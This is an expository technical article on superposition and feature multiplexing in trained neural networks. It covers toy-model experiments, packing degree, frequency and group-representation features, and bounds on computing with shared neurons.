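# Superposition and feature multiplexing in trained neural networks: how to identify them from weights and activations

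## What does it mean for features to share dimensions?

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation vector. Each entry is the output of one neuron, and the number of entries is the layer's width, or dimension. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, and nobody decides in advance what an individual neuron will respond to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by reverse-engineering the trained network from its weights and activations.

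Neural networks would be far easier to interpret if every neuron stood for one recognisable property of the input, but only some do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites neurons in an image classifier that detect curves, but adds that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Several different arrangements inside a network can produce a polysemantic neuron, and a method that reads one arrangement correctly can misread another.

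### Features as directions

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively favored defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define them as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. A looser definition is enough here, in which a feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents. For example, "is written in French" is a feature with the values 0 and 1.

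Suppose there are $d$ features with values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ and a layer of $m$ neurons. The standard model gives each feature $i$ a direction $w_i$ in the $m$-dimensional space of activations and adds the directions up, each scaled by the value of its feature:

$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the directions. The features can be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The claim that trained networks store their features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Some of the evidence comes from older work on word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also support the hypothesis by pointing out that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored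 feature in a single step. The hypothesis probably does not hold for every concept, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note reported counterexamples in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The definitions below require only that the particular features under study are stored linearly.

Neurons are also directions in activation space, namely its coordinate axes. Whether they deserve special attention depends on the layer. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training, and Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A word embedding has no privileged basis, because one can apply any invertible matrix to it, undo that matrix in the next layer's weights, and get a network that computes the same function with different coordinates. Even when a layer has a privileged basis, its features need not align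 with neurons. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, the architecture fixes the axes, but training determines the feature directions.

### Mixed neurons without overlap

The mildest kind of sharing involves no conflict between features at all. Take two features and two neurons, with one feature on each neuron, so that $h = (f_1, f_2)$. Now rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. The directions become $w_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w_2 = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the activations become

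$$h = \left( \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}} \right).$$

Both neurons now respond to both features, so each would look polysemantic if inspected alone. The feature directions are still orthogonal, since their inner product is $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0$. Projecting $h$ onto $w_1$ returns exactly $f_1$, whatever the value of $f_2$, and rotating back restores the original code.

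Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of how crowded a layer is. Bereska and Gavves list this rotation, redundancy caused by noise in training, and a real shortage of room as competing explanations of polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues also describe work in which random initialisation puts several features on the same neuron even though the layer has room for all of them. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* followed two exchanges in which others had assumed that superposition and polysemanticity were the same.

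### Overlapping directions

Superposition is about the directions and ignores the neurons. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define it by two conditions on a set of features:

1. Interference: every feature in the set has a direction with a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning a map from activations back to feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

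The measure of recovery is the coefficient of determination. If $\hat f_i$ is the decoder's estimate of feature $i$, then

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]},$$

and the second condition requires $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. A score of 1 is perfect recovery. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value.

The rotated code fails the first condition, no matter how mixed its neurons look. When one projects $h$ onto $w_i$, every other active feature whose direction overlaps $w_i$ adds something to the reading. This error is called interference, and the rotated code does not have it.

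Under an older definition that is still widely used, superposition means having more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues defined it this way, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, and Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a layer of dimension $n$ that linearly represents many more than $n$ features. Two features can meet the newer definition without meeting this one. Suppose their directions lie in a plane, 60 degrees apart. Projecting $h$ onto $w_1$ gives $f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2$, which is contaminated by the second feature, but a linear decoder that inverts the matrix $W$ recovers both values exactly. The directions overlap and the values are recoverable, so the pair meets both of the newer conditions, although the plane holds no more features than it has dimensions.

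Overlap and crowding thus need separate measures. Shi and colleagues introduce the packing degree to measure crowding. It is the number of recoverable features divided by the number of dimensions, for a stated tolerance and class of decoder. (They count only features that overlap with another, while the simpler count used here also includes features that have a dimension to themselves.) The rotated code and the 60-degree pair both have packing degree 1. When the packing degree is above 1, the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, because an $m$-dimensional space has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions.

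### Two features in one dimension

A packing degree can exceed 1, even though two unknowns do not in general fit into one number. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case in which two unknowns nearly fit. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A single neuron without a ReLU stores their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$, so the features' directions are $+1$ and $-1$ on the same line.

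One decoder reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second: $\hat f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\hat f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Another is the best linear decoder, which for the first feature works out as $\hat f_1 = p + h/2$. With $p = 0.1$ the four possible inputs look like this:

| $f_1$, $f_2$ | Probability | $h$ | ReLU estimate of $f_1$ | Best linear estimate of $f_1$ |
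|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel and it decodes both as absent. Its mean squared error on $f_1$ is therefore $p^2 = 0.01$. The variance of $f_1$ is $p(1-p) = 0.09$, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.01/0.09 \approx 0.89$. The linear decoder is wrong in every row, and its mean squared error is 0.045, half the variance, so $R^2 = 0.5$.

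Making the features rarer widens the gap. At $p = 0.01$ the ReLU decoder reaches about 0.99, while the linear one stays at 0.5 because half of the variation in $h$ always comes from the other feature. At $p = 0.5$ the ReLU decoder scores 0. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, which in this literature means that each feature is inactive on most inputs. When features are sparse, sharing a neuron can reduce the total error. At $p = 0.1$, giving the neuron to $f_1$ alone and always reporting $f_2$ as 0 produces a total squared error of 0.1, compared with 0.02 for sharing. Always guessing 0.1 for $f_2$ would lower the unshared error only to 0.09. The next section uses trained toy models to examine whether training finds such arrangements.

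What is the packing degree of this neuron? At a tolerance of 0.12 it is 2 for the ReLU decoder and 0 for linear decoders. At a tolerance of 0.05 it is 0 for every decoder that could exist, since $h = 0$ both when neither feature is active and when both are, and no amount of cleverness separates inputs that produce the same activation. A packing degree quoted without its decoder and tolerance means nothing. Shi and colleagues distinguish four classes of decoder:

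- Linear: a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A linear probe, the commonest tool for testing whether a layer contains a property, belongs here.
- Linear plus a nonlinearity: the same sum followed by a function such as the ReLU. The part of a ReLU sparse autoencoder that turns activations into feature values works this way.
- Sparse optimisation: a search, run afresh for each input, for a sparse set of feature values that reproduces $h$.
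- Unrestricted: any function at all.

The choice of decoder also matters at scale. If as many as $k$ features can be active together, a single linear map that recovers every such combination needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$, according to results that Shi and colleagues collect. Sparse optimisation needs a width roughly proportional to $k$ if the directions are suitably arranged. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, any linear decoder leaves at least $d - m$ features' worth of variance unexplained. The single neuron above meets this limit exactly, with half of each feature's variance lost. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

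Prieto and colleagues show that a linear decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions when features tend to occur together, because the data can then occupy fewer directions than there are features. In their models of word co-occurrence, the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", so the overlap between the two features improves the reconstruction. They call this linear superposition. The example of two features in one neuron is a case of nonlinear superposition, where only a nonlinear decoder can recover the features within the tolerance.

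### What "multiplexing" means

All these arrangements put several features on the same neurons. "Multiplexing" is the natural word for this, although its use is not settled. In engineering, it means sending several signals at once through one channel, often by giving each signal its own frequency band or time slot. *Multiplexed coding using differentially synchronized spikes* (Lankarany and Prescott, 2018) explains this meaning before proposing a version for the brain. Other neuroscientists use the word for single neurons that switch back and forth between two stimuli, as in *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex*. In machine learning, "data multiplexing" usually means merging several inputs into one pass through a network to save computation, as in *RevMUX* (2024). The closest precedent for the sense needed here is *Multi-Head Attention as a Source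 of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026), which applies the word to an activation vector that carries information about meaning and position along largely distinct directions.

From here on, multiplexing means carrying several features on the same neurons or coordinates, whether or not their directions overlap. The rotated code is an example of multiplexing without superposition. The 60-degree pair is an example of superposition with packing degree 1, and the neuron that stores $f_1 - f_2$ has packing degree 2 under a ReLU decoder at the looser tolerance.

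### Frequencies as features

Not every feature is a yes-or-no property that is usually off. Some of the best-understood networks work with residues. A residue modulo $p$ is the remainder after division by $p$, so the hours on a clock face are residues modulo 12. Such quantities are periodic, and a circle represents them well. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, place the residue $a$ at the angle $2\pi k a/p$, which gives it the coordinates

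$$\big(\cos(2\pi k a/p),\ \sin(2\pi k a/p)\big).$$

This pair is a frequency channel. At $k = 1$ the residues go round the circle once in their usual order, and at $k = 2$ they go round twice. If $p$ is prime, every frequency from 1 to $p - 1$ keeps all $p$ residues at separate points and changes only their order. If $k$ and $p$ share a factor greater than 1, some residues land on the same point, as 0 and 3 do when $p = 6$ and $k = 2$.

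The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. Given one number $x[a]$ for each residue, for instance the weights from each possible input to one neuron, it computes

$$\hat x[k] = \sum_{a=0}^{p-1} x[a]\, e^{-2\pi i k a/p}.$$

The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, and the squared magnitude of $\hat x[k]$ is the power at frequency $k$. For example, with $p = 6$, the weights $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ are all nonzero, but their transform is zero except at $k = 2$ and $k = 4$ because they form a pure cosine of frequency 2. For real numbers, $k$ and $p - k$ always have equal power, since they describe the same cosine and sine with the rotation reversed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pairing in trained networks, where each neuron's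 weights settle on one frequency and its mirror image. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, turns each number into cosine and sine pairs for a small set of frequencies. Networks that learn to add modulo $p$ generally combine a few such frequencies, using an algorithm described in a later section.

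Several frequencies can share the same neurons, often without needing to be in superposition. Each frequency channel takes two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so ten neurons can hold five channels in mutually perpendicular planes, and each neuron can still respond to all five. A sixth channel would force some directions to overlap. The trick that worked for $f_1 - f_2$ would not help much then, because frequency channels are never off. The cosine and sine trace a circle of radius 1, so every input activates every channel in full.

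A sensible count of frequencies also has to use linear decoders or something close to them. When $p$ is prime, a single channel identifies $a$, and an unrestricted decoder can calculate every other frequency from $a$. Two dimensions would then count as containing all the channels.

### Groups, cosets and irreducible representations

Addition modulo $p$ is an example of a more general structure called a group, which is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third. A group has an identity element, which changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the cyclic group $C_6$ consists of the residues 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6. The triangle group $D_3$ consists of the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle: the identity $e$, the rotations $r$ by 120 degrees and $r^2$ by 240 degrees, and three reflections $s$, $rs$ and $r^2s$.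 The order in which elements are combined doesn't matter in $C_6$, but it does in $D_3$, where $sr$ equals $r^2s$ rather than $rs$.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and a coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. In $C_6$, the subgroup $\{0, 3\}$ has the cosets $\{0, 3\}$, $\{1, 4\}$ and $\{2, 5\}$, which divide the group into equal parts. In $D_3$, the three rotations form a subgroup, and the three reflections are its other coset. For the smaller subgroup $\{e, s\}$, the side of the shift matters, since multiplying by $r$ on the left gives $\{r, rs\}$ and multiplying on the right gives $\{r, r^2s\}$. When the modulus is prime, the only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the looser notion of approximate cosets.

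A representation assigns each group element $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying matrices reproduces the group operation: $\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin et al., 2026) starts from a representation that every finite group has, in which each element gets its own coordinate. Multiplying the whole group by $g$ shuffles the coordinates, so $\rho(g)$ is a permutation matrix, six by six for both example groups. A single change of basis splits all these matrices into smaller blocks along the diagonal. The blocks that can't be split further are the irreducible representations, or irreps.

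For $C_6$ the blocks are single complex numbers, $\rho_k(a) = e^{2\pi i k a/6}$ for $k = 0, \dots, 5$. These are the frequencies again, and the change of basis is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. $D_3$ has two irreps of size one. The first sends every element to 1, and the other sends rotations to 1 and reflections to $-1$. Its third irrep uses two-by-two matrices that rotate and reflect the plane as the symmetries do:

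$$\rho(r) = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(s) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Single numbers would not be enough for $D_3$, because numbers commute and its elements do not. The group Fourier transform generalises the formula for residues by putting these matrices in place of the exponentials:

$$\hat x[\rho] = \sum_{g} \rho(g)^{\dagger}\, x[g],$$

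where the dagger denotes the conjugate transpose. The result is one small matrix per irrep, with $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$ entries in all for $D_3$, and its power again measures how much of a neuron's weights belongs to each irrep.

Cosets and irreps are different ideas, but they can describe the same neuron. Consider a neuron on $C_6$ that outputs 1 for the residues 0 and 3 and 0 for the rest, so it detects one coset perfectly. Its output is also a constant plus a pure wave of frequency 2, since it equals $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\cos(2\pi \cdot 2a/6)$ for every residue $a$. The two descriptions agree on all six residues, so measuring the neuron's output on them cannot show that one is right and the other wrong.

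## When does training pack more features than dimensions?

Shi and colleagues chose the weights of the one-neuron code $h = f_1 - f_2$ by hand. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such codes, using networks small enough that they could check by inspecting the weights.

### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. Here the input is a list of $d$ feature values and the narrow layer has $m$ dimensions. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is 0. The network computes

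$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The same matrix $W$ encodes and decodes, so each feature has one direction $w_i$ for both purposes. Its estimate contains a signal, an interference term and a bias:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

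where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. The experimenters control $p$ and the importances and then inspect the directions that come out.

One experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, training gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, as a linear network does. As $p$, the probability that a feature is active, fell, pairs of features came to share a line, pointing in opposite directions as in $f_1 - f_2$. The less important features paired up first, and at the lowest values of $p$ every feature shared its dimensions with others.

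Training can therefore give a feature its own dimension, make it share dimensions with other features, or drop it. In the weights, $w_i$ has length near 1 if feature $i$ is represented and near 0 if it is dropped. The inner products of $w_i$ with the other features' directions show whether it shares dimensions. For a dropped feature, the bias sets the output to a constant, the feature's average value.

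A small calculation shows why the ReLU makes the difference. Take two equally important features, one dimension and no bias, and give the features the weights $a$ and $b$. Consider only the two inputs in which a single feature is active, with value 1. Without the ReLU, the squared errors add up to

$$(1-a^2)^2 + (1-b^2)^2 + 2a^2b^2 = 1 + (1 - a^2 - b^2)^2.$$

A linear network's error on these two inputs is never below 1, and dropping one feature already achieves 1, so making the features share a dimension can't lower the error further. With the ReLU, the weights $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ reproduce the code $f_1 - f_2$, which brings the error to 0. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the signal.

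Elhage and colleagues trained many networks with two features and one dimension to map the boundaries between the three outcomes. They varied $p$ and made the second feature from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. They also calculated the loss of three candidate solutions, $W = (1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The candidate with the lowest loss changes abruptly as sparsity and importance vary, and the trained networks broadly followed the calculated boundaries. The features shared the dimension only when they were sparse enough, and the required sparsity depended on their relative importance.

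In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the bias-free case exactly and found a fourth arrangement beyond the three candidates. When both features are common and important, both weights can settle near $1/\sqrt2$, so the neuron stores something close to the features' sum. Their directions overlap completely, but no decoder can reliably separate their values, so the arrangement fails the recoverability condition for superposition.

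### How much overlap is unavoidable?

Once features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a short argument gives the minimum total. Let every direction have length 1 and collect all the inner products in the $d \times d$ matrix $G = W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to $d$, which is also the sum of the eigenvalues of $G$. Since $W$ has only $m$ rows, at most $m$ of those eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of all the entries of $G$ add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and $m$ numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. Therefore

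$$\sum_{i,j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \lambda_r^2 \;\ge\; m\left(\frac{d}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{d^2}{m}.$$

Subtracting the diagonal, which contributes $d$, leaves

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

Elhage and colleagues found that, at 90% sparsity, training arranged five features in a plane as a regular pentagon, which meets the bound exactly. For five features in two dimensions, the bound is $5 \times 3/2 = 7.5$. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with inner product 0.309, and two at 144 degrees, with inner product $-0.809$. The squares are 0.0955 and 0.6545, so each direction contributes $2(0.0955 + 0.6545) = 1.5$, and all five contribute 7.5.

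An arrangement can meet the bound and still be poor, because squaring discards the signs. Four features in a plane can form two opposite pairs on perpendicular lines, or two pairs that each share one of two perpendicular directions. Both arrangements reach the minimum total of 4. The ReLU removes the interference between opposite features, but features that share a direction are indistinguishable. In the pentagon, features 144 degrees apart interfere negatively, which is harmless when only one feature is active. Features 72 degrees apart interfere positively, and the trained networks used a negative bias to remove this interference and longer feature vectors to compensate for the weakened signal.

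The bound matters more directly for linear decoders. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear decoder that reads each feature along its own direction has a total error of at least $d(d-m)/m$ times that variance. Shi and colleagues compare this with the minimum for any linear decoder, which is $d - m$ times the variance and is reached with the best choice of reading directions. For the pentagon, the two bounds are 7.5 and 3 times the variance.

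High-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, but the small overlaps between them add up. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03. With 10,000 features, however, each feature's squared overlaps with the others must sum to at least 9 on average. Projecting onto a feature's direction would then pick up interference with nine times the variance of the signal. Making the features rarer would not improve this ratio, because sparsity reduces the variance of both signal and interference.

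Even a nonlinear decoder can recover only a limited number of features. If each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, adding features increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, to conclude that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, $m$. Up to an unknown constant, their limit is $1/(p \ln(1/p))$ features per dimension, which is about 22 at $p = 0.01$ and 145 at $p = 0.001$. They caution that the connection to the toy network is not entirely straightforward.

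### Fractions of a dimension

Total overlap describes a whole layer. To describe one feature's share, Elhage and colleagues define its fractional dimension. For any feature with a nonzero direction, their formula is equivalent to

$$D_i = \Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}{\|w_i\|^4}\Big)^{-1},$$

and a dropped feature has $D_i = 0$. A represented feature perpendicular to all others has $D_i = 1$, and overlap lowers the value. The commonest shapes have these fractions:

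| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | One feature's inner products with the others | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 and −0.809, twice each | 2/5 |

These values appeared in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, the average number of dimensions per represented feature plateaued at 1 and 1/2, and the fractions for individual features clustered around the values in the table. The 30 dimensions had split into small perpendicular subspaces, each containing one of these shapes. Features in different subspaces do not interfere with each other, which limits how many can interfere at once. The researchers suspected that such tidy geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

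The shapes distort when some features are rarer than others. If one of the five features in a pentagon becomes rarer than the rest, the other four directions move towards its direction. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature. Gradient descent, the usual training method, can get stuck in one shape when another has a lower loss, so the researchers had to train each network in this experiment several times and keep the best result.

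A fractional dimension describes geometry but does not guarantee that features can be recovered. In the triangle, the ReLU decoder recovers any single active feature exactly, but if all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero and the activation is the same as for an input with no active features. The geometry suggests a packing degree of 1.5, which holds only if such inputs are rare.

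### A different task and a sharper threshold

How much of this depends on the toy network's particular task? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied one that they could solve with algebra. Their network does not rebuild its features. It predicts a single number, $y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of its $m$ neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the squares and a bias. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

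$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2.$$

$\kappa = \mathbb{E}[f_i^4]$ is the fourth moment, or kurtosis, which is large when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally extreme. The first sum is the loss from giving each $f_i^2$ the wrong weight. The second is the loss from products $f_i f_j$, which overlapping directions add to the output but which are not in the target.

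Two features of equal importance ($v_1 = v_2 = 1$) and one neuron are enough to find the threshold. Dropping one feature gives a loss of $\kappa - 1$. If the features share the neuron equally, the best squared weight for each is $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, and the loss is $4(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. Sharing gives the lower loss exactly when $\kappa$ exceeds 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

Sparsity raises kurtosis. For features that are uniformly distributed around zero when active, $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, so sharing dimensions can reduce the loss once $p$ is below 0.6. Scherlis and colleagues call the fractions $D_i$ capacity and prove that they add up to at most $m$. With many features, the solution gives each feature capacity until adding more would reduce the loss no more than giving it to another feature. Features with importance above a cutoff $\lambda$ get a whole dimension, those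 below $2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$ get nothing, and those in between share. At $p = 0.1$ the kurtosis is 18, and the sharing range covers an 8.5-fold difference in importance. When $\kappa \le 3$, no features share, and the $m$ most important features take one dimension each.

The same three outcomes for features occur in the new task, but the polytopes do not. In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions form one large block instead of many small shapes. This makes individual neurons harder to interpret, because every neuron in a large block mixes many features however the layer is rotated. When the blocks are small, at least one rotation leaves each neuron with only a few features.

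### Features that occur together

Both of these models assume independent features, but properties of real text and images tend to occur in groups. Elhage and colleagues tested simple cases of dependent features. When two features were always active together, training gave them perpendicular directions if there was room and placed them side by side if there was not. With even less room, the network stored only their sum. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions, where their interference does the least harm.

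Prieto and colleagues trained the same ReLU autoencoder on features with correlations from real text. Each of the roughly 1.6 million inputs records which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the", occur in a Wikipedia passage. Each word is a feature, so the researchers know every feature's true value. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports terms and proper names. With 800 dimensions, the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

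The size of the weights explains the effect of weight decay. A network that relies on the ReLU to filter out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each of the $d$ features, so its squared weights sum to roughly $d$. If the features vary together, a network can instead project them onto the $m$ directions in which the data vary most, and its squared weights sum to only $m$. Overlap between related words then helps, as it did for "December" and "Christmas". An experiment with 12 artificial features, correlated in a ring like the months, showed the switch between the two strategies. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle that mirrored the correlations. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension.

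Both strategies can operate in one network, and even on one feature. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on ordinary passages but close to 0 when the word was the only one in the input. The network recovered these words largely from the other words in the passage, while the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives in similar passages without them. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to an $R^2$ of 0.5, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

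In the text model, the names of the months lay on a circle, with no two perpendicular, and a linear decoder recovered all twelve with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Networks trained to add modulo $p$ also contain circles, although their inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to a different kind of feature. Each month is a presence-coding feature, which is either present or absent, and the twelve share a few dimensions. The circle in an addition network comes from two value-coding features, the cosine and sine of an angle, each stored as a number along its own direction. The addition network kept 94% accuracy when the researchers removed everything outside the cosine and sine directions, but fell to 3% when they removed only those directions. A circle in the weights therefore doesn't show by itself whether its points are separate features or values of the same two features.

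### Computing on shared neurons

A useful layer has to compute new values as well as rebuild stored ones. It usually does this with neurons that have their own nonlinearity, which changes the codes that training produces. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the narrow layer itself and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When the features were common, each neuron carried one feature. As the features became rarer, groups of neurons began to act as binary codes, and at $p \le 0.04$ each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

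They then changed the target from $f_i$ to its absolute value $|f_i|$, with active features now ranging from $-1$ to 1. The standard circuit uses two neurons per feature, because $|f| = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-f)$, and a network with three features and six neurons learned this circuit. In a network with 100 features and only 40 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common. When features were rare ($p = 0.001$), every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network still usefully approximated the absolute values.

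The researchers traced how some of the shared neurons worked. A typical one has lopsided weights and computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2\big),$$

then sends $\tfrac12 u$ to the output for $|f_1|$ and $2u$ to the output for $|f_2|$. If $f_2 = -1$ and $f_1 = 0$, then $u = \tfrac12$. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives a stray $\tfrac14$. If $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$, then $u = 2$. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive nothing. The lopsided weights have shielded one feature by concentrating the interference on the other.

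Another neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1)$ and feeds the second output with weight $-4$ would cancel the stray signal exactly. Stronger inhibition would also work, because the final ReLU sets negative values to zero. However, the inhibition causes errors when both features are positive. If $f_1 = f_2 = 1$, a separate neuron for positive $f_2$ contributes 1, the shared neuron contributes 3 and the inhibiting neuron contributes $-4$, so the second output is 0 instead of 1. As with storage, the circuit moves its errors onto inputs where two features are active together.

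An absolute value depends on only one feature, while a logical AND combines two. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) uses AND as its basic test of computation. The input is a list of $d$ bits, at most $k$ of which are 1, and the layer has to make the AND of every pair available, which requires $d(d-1)/2$ outputs. With far fewer neurons than pairs, the layer can't give every pair its own neuron. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that sparsity allows the same weights to serve unrelated pairs.

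In the construction Shi and colleagues describe, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of $-1$, so it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{number of active connected inputs} - 1)$ and responds only if at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of inputs $i$ and $j$, one averages the neurons connected to both. If $i$ and $j$ are the only active inputs, each of these neurons outputs 1, so their average is 1. If $i$ is active and $j$ is not, a neuron in this group responds only if it also connects to another active input.

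Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 20,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with probability 0.05. The inputs form 499,500 pairs, and about 50 neurons connect to both members of any given pair. If $i$ and one unrelated input are active, about one in twenty of the 50 neurons for the pair $i$ and $j$ responds by accident, so the reading for "$i$ and $j$" is about 0.05 instead of 0. A threshold at one half removes this error. If many inputs were active at once, the accidental responses would add up and the scheme would fail.

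### Why storing is cheaper than computing

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons needs to grow no faster than $\log^8 d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, provided that each input bit has its own coordinate. If the inputs are already in superposition, a width of roughly $\sqrt d$ is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both results are for very large $d$, since even with a million inputs, $\log_2^8 d$ is about 25 billion.

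Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, approached the problem from the other side and proved what they present as the first lower bounds. They count the information in the weights. Suppose that a network must output a list of $N$ ANDs in an order that the user chooses, and that one architecture must be able to produce every order, depending only on its weights. There are $N!$ orders, so the weights must be able to hold at least $\log_2 N!$ bits, which is roughly $N \log_2 N$. A network with a fixed number of $m \times m$ layers and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of $m^2$ bits. Hence

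$$m \;\ge\; c\sqrt{N \log N}$$

for some constant $c$. For a million ANDs, $\log_2 N!$ is about 18.5 million bits. A single square layer with 8-bit weights would need to be about 1,500 neurons wide to hold them. The bound keeps the same form when the network may err on a fixed fraction, below one half, of a chosen set of test inputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks with a width on the order of $\sqrt N \log N$ that compute every such list exactly when at most two inputs are active, so their lower bound is nearly tight.

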